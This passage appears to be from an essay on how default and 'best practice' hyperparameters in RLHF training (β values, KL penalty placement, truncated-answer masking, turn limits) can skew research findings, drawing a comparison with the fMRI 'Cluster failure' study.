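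A default can affect one measure in an experiment but not another. For every mixture of pretraining data, Zhao and colleagues got similar accuracy with β at 0 and at 0.001. In their main PPO example, raising β to 0.01 also made little difference to how often the model's first answer was correct. But the chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct fell towards the end of training at 0.001 and stayed steady at 0.01. A paper about the variety of a model's answers would therefore need to consider the choice between these two values, which a paper about first-attempt accuracy could safely ignore.

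A setting can also help one team and harm another. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss had helped in the DAPO experiments. Verma turned on the same kind of setting because guides recommended it, and training stalled. Many of the model's reasonable answers reached the length limit, so the setting removed most of the batch. Too few answers remained in each GRPO group for their rewards to differ, so the model had little to learn from. Allowing longer answers fixed the problem.

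TRL leaves this setting off, so the default would have been safer than the recommended practice. Verma concludes that a "best practice" is a default tuned for the context it came from. The same applies to values copied from a strong paper, since they may have been chosen for longer answers or a larger model.

In another case, Verma at first blamed the model when a trained search agent did badly on questions requiring several searches. But the agent could take only a limited number of turns, and raising the limit to four increased accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. A paper based on results from the old limit might have reported that the model couldn't combine facts from several sources.

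The fourth premise is false as a general claim. All nine papers report tests, and several acknowledge what they left untested. The premise does hold for particular choices, such as the placement of the KL penalty in Zhao and colleagues' GRPO runs and the value of β in Rodríguez and colleagues' baseline. But neither case clearly illustrates the whole argument. Zhao and colleagues disclosed the placement, and one of them had decades of experience in reinforcement learning. No one has shown that β changed Rodríguez and colleagues' conclusion.

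### The case for keeping defaults

Shared settings can make results easier to compare. If two groups test different datasets with the same trainer and defaults, a difference in their results is more likely to come from the data. Zhao and colleagues benefited from this in their main experiments, where they changed the pretraining mixture and kept the PPO settings constant.

Reusing settings is less convincing when comparing algorithms. When GRPO was run with PPO's settings, it was less stable than PPO and its accuracy collapsed briefly in many runs, but the settings may have suited PPO better. β also multiplied a penalty in the reward for one algorithm and in the loss for the other, so the same value had a different effect in each. A fair comparison would give each algorithm the same tuning budget.

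A lack of money or hardware is a better defense. The wide search with DeepSpeed-Chat covered 324 possible combinations of five settings, and each run took about 11 hours on eight A100s. Trying them all would have taken about 28,500 GPU-hours, and the researchers didn't finish every combination. Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't use mini-batches larger than 64 because they ran out of memory. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs and found that most published advice assumed a much larger cluster.

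But a small budget doesn't rule out testing the one setting most likely to change the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues could have trained one of their 150-million-parameter models with GRPO and the penalty in the reward. Glass and colleagues could have used some of their five repeated runs to try other learning rates, although they would then have known less about how much results vary by chance. Without any extra training, researchers can also report the library version and, as Verma advises, record what share of each batch a setting removes. That record would have exposed the problem with truncated answers immediately.

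The choices also came from respected research. Hugging Face lists OpenAI's code for its 2019 and 2020 papers among the references on the page for TRL's PPO trainer. A beginner has good reason to trust OpenAI's starting values over their own first guess. However, those papers support the values only for the tasks they cover. Values can also change when a library implements a paper's method, as the learning rate did in the first DPO trainer.

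The strongest objection is that experienced teams made the same mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the KL penalty with the wrong gradient, and expert developers copied it into several libraries. A beginner using one of them could hardly be expected to find an error that took a new mathematical analysis to uncover. Better courses would help beginners choose β or a dataset, but not notice an error in a formula that specialists also believed was correct.

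This weakens the claim about newcomers more than the worry about defaults. If experts and beginners keep the same faulty choice, more research depends on it, and papers that agree with each other may share the same error. Inexperience may still matter for choices that an expert would recognize as unsuitable, such as a 53-token limit for essays. The nine papers don't show which faulty choices experts would recognize and which they would keep.

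### A comparison with brain imaging

Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, faced a similar problem with their software. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They divided the people into random groups and ran about three million analyses as if the people had been doing a task. The packages should have reported a false effect about 5% of the time, but the rate reached 70% with some settings for methods that look for clusters of active points.

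The sources of error included a default, an assumption and a bug. FSL's default threshold for forming clusters was looser than SPM's, and looser thresholds produced more false effects. The methods also assumed that the similarity between neighboring points fades with distance in a particular way, but in real scans it fades more slowly than that. AFNI had a bug that went unnoticed for 15 years.

Eklund and colleagues could measure the error rate because they knew the right answer in advance, since resting people have no task to respond to. RLHF researchers rarely have that advantage, but they can come close by splitting runs of the same algorithm into two groups and checking for a difference, as Henderson and colleagues did with simulated robots. This check measures how often chance differences look like real ones. It wouldn't reveal a biased loss, because both groups would share the bias.

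Eklund and colleagues couldn't tell from the error rate how many published findings were wrong. They first wrote that their results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, then withdrew the number in a correction. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the most doubtful settings.
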